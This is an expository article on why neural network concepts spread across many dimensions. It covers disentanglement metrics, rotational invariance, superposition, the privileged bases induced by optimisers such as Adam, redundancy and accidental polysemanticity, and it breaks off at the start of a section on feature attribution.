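# Concepts spread across many dimensions: why neural representations are hard to explain after training, and which training objectives give each concept its own dimension

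## What it means for a concept to be spread over many dimensions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer, and computes its output from them. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and each position in the list is a dimension. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, a dimension is also called a neuron. The most common such function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

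People who want to know why a network produced some output would like to read concepts directly from these numbers. A concept is a property of the input that a person can recognise and name, such as past tense in a sentence or the colour red in a picture. The numbers are hard to read because a single concept usually contributes a little to many dimensions, and each dimension carries parts of several concepts. An explanation that attributes the output to single dimensions can therefore be badly wrong. Some researchers try to recover the concepts from the trained network, while others change the training so that each concept has its own dimension.

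A representation with n dimensions is a point in n-dimensional space, and each dimension is one axis of that space. Most directions in the space don't lie along any axis, so a concept can have its own direction without having its own dimension. A linear readout still recovers such a concept by multiplying each coordinate by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

### Local and distributed codes

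Connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, were already arguing in the 1980s over what a single unit should stand for. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a code local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed code, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. They favoured distributed codes because such codes generalise without extra machinery. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections of the chimpanzee pattern, which also affects the similar pattern for gorillas. A local code has separate units for the two apes, so nothing carries over unless the designer adds a mechanism. They granted that local units make it easier for the theorist to know what the parts of the network stand for.

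Smolensky (1988) concluded in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that if concepts are patterns over many units, a complete and precise account of the system will generally be tractable only at the level of the units, and any account in terms of concepts will be partial or approximate. Much of the later work on explaining networks in effect tests how far that is true.

### Three things that go by the name "entangled"

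The 1986 definition combines two properties, that many units represent each entity and that each unit helps represent many entities. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky added a third property, that distributed patterns can represent far more elements than there are units. Writers still use "distributed" or "entangled" for any of the three, which causes much confusion because each can occur without the others.

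A spread concept is carried by many dimensions, each contributing a little. A mixed dimension responds to several unrelated concepts; *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this polysemanticity. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart, though these angles are far from perpendicular. Projecting a point onto the first concept's direction then gives the value of the first concept minus half the value of each of the others. This interference comes from storing more concepts than dimensions, and it is tolerable only if the concepts seldom occur together.

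*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, to distinguish superposition from the more benign compositional code. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a red square activates two of them. The *object* is spread over several dimensions, but each concept has its own, so a person can interpret every neuron. A dense code needs only four on-off neurons, because four bits have sixteen settings. However, no neuron in that code means anything by itself, a linear readout cannot in general pick out "red", and the code cannot represent two objects at once.

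Olah also mentioned another sense of "distributed", in which a readable code has been rotated so that concepts no longer line up with the axes. The rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, so he set this case aside as trivial for his purposes. But it matters a great deal to anyone who reads or edits single dimensions, and it is the simplest case that shows what goes wrong.

### Two concepts, rotated

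Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store two concepts, say how positive a sentence is (a) and how formal it is (b), each on a scale from −1 to 1. A one-concept-per-dimension code would set the first dimension to a and the second to b. The network stores this instead:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Dividing the sum of the two coordinates by √2 gives back a exactly, and dividing their difference by √2 gives back b. Any later layer that begins by multiplying the representation by a weight matrix can therefore undo the change within that matrix and compute exactly what it would have computed from a and b. Distances between sentences also stay the same.

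h₁ alone determines only the sum of a and b, and h₂ alone determines only their difference. If h₁ is 0, the sentence might be neutral on both scales, very positive and very informal, or rather negative and rather formal. Changing either coordinate by itself also changes both concepts. Raising h₁ by 1, for example, raises both a and b by about 0.71. Both concepts are spread and both dimensions are mixed, but there is no superposition, because the two concepts lie at right angles in two dimensions.

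Nothing so far favors the original axes over the rotated ones. A layer has a privileged basis if the architecture or the training treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A ReLU, for example, treats them differently. Applied to the rotated code, it would set h₂ to zero whenever b exceeded a, losing information that it would preserve in the original code.

### Measuring mixing and spreading separately

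*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed the scores that most later work builds on. Computing them requires data whose true concepts are known, typically images from a graphics program. For each concept, the evaluator trains a probe, a small predictor that estimates the concept from the representation, and records how much the probe relies on each dimension. The results form an importance matrix R with one row per dimension and one column per concept, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting concept j. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines R so that no entry is negative and every column sums to 1. For a linear probe, Rᵢⱼ is the absolute weight on dimension i in the probe for concept j, divided by the sum of that probe's absolute weights.

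Both scores use entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided into shares. With n shares and logarithms to base n, entropy is 0 when one share makes up the whole total and 1 when all shares are equal. K is the number of concepts and L is the number of dimensions.

The disentanglement score D works along the rows. Divide row i by its sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ, and set

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

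which is one minus the normalised entropy. Dᵢ is 1 if dimension i serves a single concept and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall D is an average that weights each dimension by its share of the total importance, so dead dimensions, which predict nothing, hardly count.

The completeness score C works down the columns, which already sum to 1:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The completeness score for concept j is 1 if the concept depends on one dimension and 0 if it depends equally on all of them. The overall completeness score, C, is the unweighted average over concepts. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that some authors call disentanglement (D) modularity and completeness (C) compactness.

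For the rotated code, the probe for a puts weight 1/√2 on both coordinates, and the probe for b puts 1/√2 on one and −1/√2 on the other. Every entry of R is therefore ½. Each row and column is split evenly between two entries, so its entropy is 1, which gives D = 0 and C = 0. These are the lowest possible scores, even though two additions and a division are enough to recover both a and b from the code.

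Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried this at a larger scale. They took the seven known properties of photographs of a robot arm (object colour, camera height and so on) and blended them linearly, so that each property was spread about evenly over all the dimensions. In theory such a code scores 0 on both measures. With neural-network probes they measured D = 0.13 and C = 0.22, but the probes predicted the seven properties essentially perfectly. The framework therefore scores informativeness separately, based on how well the probes predict the concepts, and the 2022 version adds a score for explicitness, which is high when simple probes suffice.

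The same work connects the scores to identifiability. A concept is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling the dimensions. If D, C and informativeness are all 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many dimensions as concepts, then the dimensions are the concepts, up to order and sign. Perfect informativeness and explicitness alone guarantee only that the representation is an invertible linear mixture of the concepts, as in the rotated code.

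### Copies

D and C measure different things, although they fall together in the rotated example. Suppose a layer has eight dimensions, the first four all hold a and the other four all hold b, and the probes divide their weight evenly among the copies. The column for a then has ¼ in the first four places and 0 elsewhere, and the column for b has ¼ in the last four places and 0 elsewhere. Each dimension serves only one concept, so D = 1. Each concept is spread evenly over four dimensions, which gives it an entropy of log₈ 4 = ⅔, so C = ⅓.

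The reverse, with C high and D low, is also possible. Suppose a and b are each either 0 or 1, and one dimension stores a + 2b while a second is unused. The four combinations give the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, from which a flexible enough probe can recover a and b. Each concept is stored in one dimension, so C = 1, but that dimension is used equally for both concepts, so D = 0.

These scores depend on the probe. A linear probe with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights can do equally well using four identical copies or just one, and if it settles on one, C jumps from ⅓ to 1. On real data, the choice of probe can reverse a ranking. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared raw pixels with a β-VAE, a network whose training pushes its dimensions towards independence. On the robot-arm images, the β-VAE had the higher D with neural-network probes, 0.46 against 0.22. With random forests,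 which are collections of decision trees, the raw pixels had the higher D, 0.84 against 0.39. Nobody thinks single pixels represent "object shape" more cleanly than the dimensions of a β-VAE do, so a D score is not very informative unless the probe is also reported.

Eastwood and Williams (2018) also warned that no method can tell the right axes from rotated ones if the data depend on a linear combination of the true concepts and the distribution of those concepts looks the same from every angle, as independent bell curves of equal width do. In that case, the disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) scores depend on which orientation the method happened to learn, and only the informativeness score remains valid.

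### Matching and gaps

Researchers who prove identifiability theorems mostly report a different number, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes, they compute the correlation between every true concept and every learned dimension, pair each concept with a different dimension so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. Reordering, rescaling or flipping the sign of the dimensions does not change the MCC. When the true concepts are unknown, researchers can use the same calculation to compare two networks trained from different random starts and test whether training finds the same dimensions each time.

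If a and b are independent and vary equally, each coordinate of the rotated code correlates at 0.71 with each concept, so the MCC is 0.71. Neither dimension can be read on its own, despite this fairly high score. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) avoids misreading the score by pairing the MCC with R², the share of variance that a linear prediction from *all* the dimensions explains. For the rotated code, R² is 1. A high R² with a middling MCC indicates a linear mixture.

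The MCC also depends on how correlated the concepts are in the data, so it can change even when the network stays the same. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with three concepts. The network recovers the first exactly but lets a fraction ε of each of the other two leak into the other's dimension. If those two concepts have correlation ρ in the data, each matches its own dimension with correlation (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ). With the same leak of ε = 0.5, that correlation is 0.89 when the two concepts are uncorrelated and 0.98 when ρ is 0.8.

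Definitions of the score also differ. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) keeps the one-to-one pairing and averages the score over separate domains of data. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, take the best dimension for each concept, so one dimension can be matched to more than one concept. In the rotated example with ρ = 0.8, the one-to-one version gives 0.63, while the best-dimension version gives 0.95 because it matches both concepts to h₁.

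The mutual information gap (MIG), which Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses mutual information instead of correlation. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. For each concept, the gap is the mutual information between the concept and its most informative dimension, minus the same figure for the second most informative dimension, divided by the concept's entropy. The MIG is the average of these gaps over all concepts. A large gap means that one dimension has much more information about the concept than any other.

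This table compares the example codes, assuming the concepts are independent and each is on half the time. The last column is a score that came out of the dispute over copies.

| Code | D | C | MCC (one-to-one) | MIG | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of each concept | 1 | ⅓ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
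| Both concepts packed into one dimension | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

In the MIG column, a dimension that carries both concepts oddly gets the maximum score. The four clean copies score zero, as does the rotated representation, because the two dimensions most informative about a concept tie in both cases.

### Should harmless copies lower a score?

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as disentangled if each neuron responds to a single concept, however many neurons share that concept. Its theory concerns networks under pressure to keep activity and weights small, and this pressure does not favor one neuron over four. If four copies replace a neuron, each with half its activity and half its outgoing weight, the next layer receives 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 times the original signal. The sum of squared activities is 4 × ¼ = 1 times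 what it was, and so is the sum of squared weights. The two solutions are equally good under the theory, so a score that drops from 1 to 0 between them measures something the theory does not cover.

Their other reason, which seems stronger, is that some concepts do not fit in one dimension. A location on a floor, for example, needs at least two. Eastwood and Williams had already found this problem with images of a teapot seen from all sides. The viewing angle runs in a circle, so a single number on a line cannot represent it without a jump. Even the best model in their comparison used three dimensions for it.

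So Whittington and colleagues proposed the mutual information ratio, or MIR. For each active neuron, divide its information about its favourite concept by the sum of its information about all concepts. Average these ratios over the neurons to get r, and rescale so that indifference scores 0:

MIR = (r − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K)

They did not offer MIR as a gold standard. It can be unreliable when a neuron's response follows something like a spiral, and it tends to be low even for nearly perfect codes, because small amounts of stray information about many concepts all add to the denominator. The formula also doesn't penalize missing concepts, so a layer in which every neuron carries a and none carries b has a MIR of 1. The score therefore has to be reported with some measure of informativeness.

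Counting copies matters in practice because someone who sets one of four copies to zero to see what the concept does (an ablation) removes only a quarter of its effect and may conclude that the concept hardly matters. One alternative is to score groups of dimensions, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) does. With the four copies of a in one group and the four copies of b in another, completeness returns to 1, but only if the evaluator knows the right groups.

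The dimensions that encode a concept may each hold a different part of it instead of a copy. Suppose a is the sum of four independent parts of equal variance, each in its own dimension, and b likewise. D and MIR are still 1, and C is still ⅓. But each dimension now correlates with its concept at only 0.5, where a true copy correlates at 1, so one dimension accounts for only a quarter of the concept's variance. Of the scores in the table, only the MCC distinguishes these two cases. The difference matters for language models, where Mueller and colleagues found this pattern of high D and low C in the features that interpretability tools extract.

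All of these scores require a list of the true concepts, which doesn't exist for most data. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) observes that the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets whose factors someone fixed in advance. A high score on a dataset of teapots or robot arms is evidence only about the concepts the experimenter chose to vary.

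## Why ordinary training spreads concepts

Ordinary training rewards a network for its outputs, and many different representations produce the same outputs. A few of these representations give each concept its own dimension, but several causes lead training to ones that spread concepts across dimensions. Some of these causes leave every concept recoverable by a change of axes, while others destroy information that a change of axes can't restore.

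### Losses that ignore the axes

The clearest case is contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing its representations with each other. The network receives two altered copies of one picture, such as two crops. Training makes the representations of the two copies more similar and the representations of different pictures less similar. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product f(x)·f(x′), which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. If x₊ is the other copy of x, and x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on are unrelated pictures, the widely used InfoNCE loss is the average of

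−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x₊)) / (exp(f(x)·f(x₊)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻))) ]

This loss depends on the representations only through their dot products. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, drew the consequence in a one-line proof. Let R be a rotation matrix, which means that RᵀR is the identity. Then

(Rf(x))ᵀ(Rf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x)ᵀf(x′)

Applying the same rotation to every representation leaves their dot products unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. If f is optimal, so is Rf for any rotation R. This holds for any loss that uses only dot products or distances and puts no other constraint on the outputs. Besides InfoNCE, Wang and colleagues list the NT-Xent, hinge and spectral contrastive losses.

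Even if one optimal representation has one concept per dimension, infinitely many equally good ones do not, and training from a random start is very unlikely to reach the one that does. Wang and colleagues found that in a contrastive network trained on small photographs, almost every dimension was non-zero for every picture. The pictures that most strongly activated a single dimension included both deer and aeroplanes. Forbidding negative outputs removes much of the freedom to rotate the representation, because most rotations would make some coordinate negative.

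Networks trained on labels have a similar freedom wherever one linear layer follows another, because the second can undo a rotation of the first, as with the two rotated concepts earlier. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write this out for a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any rotation O,

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

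Weight decay, the common penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't favour any one rotation, because rotating a weight matrix leaves that sum unchanged.

Language models have the same freedom in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that an attention head compares two positions using only the product of two weight matrices, W_QᵀW_K. Rotating both matrices together doesn't change any comparison.

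### What makes the axes matter

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and some group of inputs makes the first positive and the second negative. A ReLU sets the second to zero, which moves the whole group onto the first axis, so only the first neuron's activity can distinguish these inputs from each other. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reasoned that neurons that are often active alone should therefore be the easiest to interpret. They found that neurons in an early layer of an image classifier were indeed less interpretable when their activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer.

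Researchers still disagreed in 2017 about whether single neurons were special, because earlier work had found them no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* with a large set of pictures labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels marked the exact pixels that showed the concept. For each neuron, they marked the areas of the pictures where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They then divided the overlap between these areas and a concept's labelled area by the total area the two covered. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

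A random rotation of the 256 neurons in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet image classifier trained to recognise places, reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

This is good evidence that the neuron axes differ from random directions, but much weaker evidence that each dimension represents one concept. An overlap of 0.04 is low, and a neuron that passed the threshold for several concepts received only its best label. The longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), shows one neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

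Random directions are also a weak baseline. Klindt and colleagues looked for better directions by grouping a layer's activations into clusters and using the cluster centres. They scored each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating pictures were. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons, but the gap also appeared in an untrained network, so at least part of it comes from the pictures rather than from anything the network learned.

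Rotating a representation has very different effects before and after the nonlinearity. Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's representation at pool5, after the nonlinearity, and retrained the three layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation, so the retrained layers had compensated for the rotation.

Brown and colleagues instead rotated each layer's values *before* the nonlinearity, in a network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy. They froze the rotated layers and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. The nonlinearity had acted on the wrong axes, and the later layers could not recover the information it removed.

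Those experiments rotated networks after training. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested cause and effect more directly by changing the axes before training. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the usual coordinate axes. One autoencoder had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Bird avoided normalisation, regularisation and optimisers that treat coordinates separately.

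Bird rotated a cone through the plane between two of the special directions and measured the share of representations inside it at each angle. After training, the representations clustered around the directions of the activation function, or in some cases away from them, and showed no alignment with the usual axes. They showed no such pattern before training. So the neuron axes seem to be special because the nonlinearity acts along them. But these were small networks, and clustering near an axis doesn't by itself mean that the axis carries one concept.

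### The axes of a transformer

Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token. No elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on the stream, and Elhage and colleagues gave it as an example of a representation with no privileged basis. In trained models, however, a few of its coordinates are far larger than the rest.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes these bases to Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train transformers. According to Anthropic's summary, the paper confidently rules out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

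Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam steps along (1, 1). Now rotate the weights by 45 degrees, so that the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but undoing the rotation turns this step into (1.41, 0). Adam's update therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in the original axes in both cases.

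Caples and Neuhaus followed this up in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by comparing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small samples of the data. Caples explained in a comment that SGD isn't biased against aligned solutions, but there are so many other directions that a random start is exceedingly unlikely to produce one, so a model trained with SGD has no privileged basis.

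*From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that applies a random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the result back. Models trained with OrthoAdam performed no worse, and the kurtosis of their residual stream, a measure of how extreme its largest values are, was close to 3, the value for a bell curve.

Singh tested the optimisers on pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K in each attention head. Both copies were trained on the same data in the same order. Under SGD they stayed equivalent, up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the axes, while the newer Muon does not. If Adam is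 the main reason for the large coordinates in the residual stream, models trained with Muon should show less of the effect.

Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weights, though some structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

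There is good evidence that Adam makes some axes special, but it's much less clear what those axes represent. That evidence doesn't establish that Adam gives concepts their own coordinates. Unusually large coordinates need not stand for anything a person would recognise, and Caples wrote only that Adam's separate statistics "somehow" cause features to align.

### More concepts than dimensions

A privileged basis can't give every concept its own dimension if there are more concepts than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built a small model of this situation. Its input is a list of n concept values. Each value xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

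h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores concept i, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on concept i costs.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model stores more concepts, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The best linear solution stores the m most important concepts in perpendicular directions and drops the others.

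The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile because it removes negative interference. Suppose two concepts share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and b = 0. If only the first is present, the outputs are ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both correct. The same holds if only the second is present. Errors occur only when both are present. For example, if both equal 1, they cancel and the model outputs zero for each.

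A short calculation shows when this is worth it. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a concept is present, let the first concept have importance 1, and let the second have importance I, which is at most 1. Sharing has an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6. Giving the dimension to the first concept and always guessing the average for the second has a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is therefore better when

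p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

Two equally important concepts should share the dimension if each is present less than 57% of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%, and above it the model does better to leave the second concept out.

When Elhage and colleagues trained such models, they found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a concept, letting it share and giving it a dimension of its own. With five concepts in two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

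- When all the concepts were always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four concepts as two opposite pairs.
- At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

In larger versions, the less important concepts went into superposition first and the most important ones last. High-dimensional spaces have plenty of room for superposition because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

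The compressed layer in this model is linear, so the pentagon could lie at any angle to the axes. Superposition therefore doesn't require neurons. If a layer does have neurons and stores more concepts than neurons, at least one neuron must represent more than one concept.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. Some findings about AlexNet are consistent with them. Zhou and colleagues dissected a version trained to add colour to grey pictures and found almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if networks leave out concepts that don't help with their task. They also tripled the number of neurons in the conv5 layer from 256 to 768, which gave many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. But increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more. Either the network could not separate any more concepts, or more concepts would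 not have helped with the task. A shortage of dimensions is probably only part of the explanation for mixed neurons.

### Spare neurons that repeat information

When a layer has more dimensions than it needs, training tends to spread the same information over many of them. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) trained linear probes for new tasks on randomly chosen neurons from the last layer before the output of trained image classifiers. For ResNet50, a probe on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

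The table gives the share of neurons that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The four tasks have 10, 100, 102 and 37 classes respectively.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
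| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Different random sets of neurons gave nearly the same accuracy, so the useful information wasn't concentrated in a few neurons. Random sets of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

Redundancy depends on the size of the layer. When Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, they needed about 90% of them to match the full layer. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered pictures, increased redundancy.

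Varying the strength of dropout from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference to redundancy, even though dropout switches off random neurons during training, which should reward a network for storing information in several places. A penalty on correlations between neurons also had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that any wide enough layer becomes redundant. That is plausible, because ordinary losses don't reward a network for gathering a concept into one neuron. Whittington and colleagues calculated that, under penalties on squared activity and squared weights, the total penalty is no higher for four copies than for one.

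These experiments can't distinguish clean copies of a concept from a concept mixed with others across the whole layer, because a linear probe can decode either. They also measure average accuracy, which hides differences between classes. When accuracy fell, most of the drop came from a few classes, so some of what the network had learned was probably less widely spread than the rest.

### Accidents of the random start

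Mixing can also arise by chance, even when there are plenty of dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues called this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). Random initial weights can tie two unrelated concepts to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model like the one above, but with more neurons than concepts and a penalty on the sum of absolute activations. This penalty is smaller when each concept is concentrated in one neuron. A concept with strength ½ in each of four neurons has the same length as one with strength 1 in a single neuron, but its absolute activations add up to 2 instead of 1. At the start, each concept has a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others. Training increases this difference until only that neuron represents the concept.

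Two concepts can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the concepts interfere, and training pushes them apart. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates them, as it did with h = x₁ − x₂. As long as the two concepts never occur together, the reconstruction is perfect, so the loss doesn't move either of them to an empty neuron.

If each of n concepts is assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. With 100 concepts and 1,000 neurons, this is about five pairs, about half of them with opposite signs. Reducing the expected number of opposite-sign pairs to one would take nearly 2,500 neurons, so widening a layer reduces accidental mixing quite slowly.

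Comparisons between separately trained networks confirm that the random start affects the result, but show that it doesn't fully determine it. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of networks that differed in their random starts and in the order of their training data. The matches were hardly closer in very wide networks than in narrow ones. At all but the smallest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. When two networks shared the same frozen early layers, the neurons in their later layers matched much better.

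Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also matched neurons between trained networks, and the match steadily worsened as they rotated one of the two representations. This happened even between networks with different architectures or training data.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams showed that neuron axes agree across trained networks better than rotated axes do, while Brown and colleagues showed that the neuron axes are still far from identical. Training seems to favour some axes over others without always producing the same set, so an explanation of one network's neurons may not apply to another's.

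### Concepts that occur together

The arrangement h = x₁ − x₂ fails only when both concepts are present, so it causes the least error for concepts that rarely occur together. This may explain why mixed neurons often respond to unrelated things. Concepts that often occur together cause a different kind of mixing.

Suppose two concepts a and b, such as "cow" and "grass" in a collection of photographs, each have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ = 0.8. If a linear model has only one dimension for both, it captures the most variance by storing their sum, (a + b)/√2. This has variance 1 + ρ out of a total of 2, so the mixed dimension captures 90% of the variance, compared with 82% for storing only a and predicting b from it. However, the mixed dimension can't distinguish a cow on bare ground from a meadow without cows.

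A second dimension doesn't necessarily separate the two concepts. If a and b have equal variance, their sum (a + b)/√2 and difference (a − b)/√2 are uncorrelated, even if a and b are correlated. These are also the principal components of the data, and they form the rotated code from the earlier example of positive and formal sentences. When a and b are correlated, any pressure towards uncorrelated dimensions therefore favours the mixed code over the readable one. If two concepts always occur together, no input distinguishes them, so no loss computed from those inputs can either.

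### What a change of axes can undo

Rotational freedom is the easiest cause to reverse, because the right rotation restores every concept exactly. A rotation can also recover correlated concepts exactly if the network has kept both their sum and their difference. Copies are easy to gather too. If four neurons each hold a, a rotation can turn (a, a, a, a) into (2a, 0, 0, 0), which puts the whole concept in one dimension and frees the other three.

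No change of axes can undo superposition, because m axes can give at most m concepts an axis each. The five concepts in the pentagon need five directions, but a plane has only two axes. Recovering them requires using more directions than axes and knowing that few concepts are present at once.

An accidental collision can be just as hard to undo even when most of the layer is empty. If one neuron holds x₁ − x₂ and the others hold neither concept, a rotation can move that difference to other neurons but can't separate x₁ from x₂. Separating them takes a nonlinear step, such as reading positive values as x₁ and negative values as x₂, which works only when the two concepts don't occur together. Rotation also can't recover values that a ReLU has set to zero, or the difference between two correlated concepts if the network never stored that difference.

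Even where a suitable rotation exists, we can't identify it from a loss that is equal for every rotation. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as the shape of the data, an added constraint or a person's labels.

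## How spreading misleads feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the numbers that produced it, which can be the network's inputs, such as pixels, or the dimensions of a hidden layer. People typically find the highest-scoring dimensions and then look at what each one responds to. Both steps can fail when concepts are spread across many dimensions. A dimension can get most of its score from a concept that has no effect on the output, and a concept with a large effect can leave every dimension with a score near zero.

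### Four ways to assign credit

Let h be a layer's representation of an input, and let f(h) be the output that the later layers compute from it, such as the score of a possible next word. Each method compares h with a baseline h′, which represents the absence of whatever h contains. Common baselines are all zeros, the layer's average over a dataset, and the layer's values on a second input.

Ablation sets one dimension to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the change:

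Aᵢ = f(h) − f(h with hᵢ replaced by hᵢ′)

Zero ablation uses hᵢ′ = 0, and mean ablation uses the dimension's average. Either way, every dimension needs its own run of the network.

Gradient times activation estimates the same change from the slope of f at h:

Gᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) · ∂f/∂hᵢ

This is much cheaper, because one backward pass gives the slopes for all dimensions. But the slope at h may be a poor guide to what happens further away. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to h:

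IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ (h′ + t(h − h′)) dt

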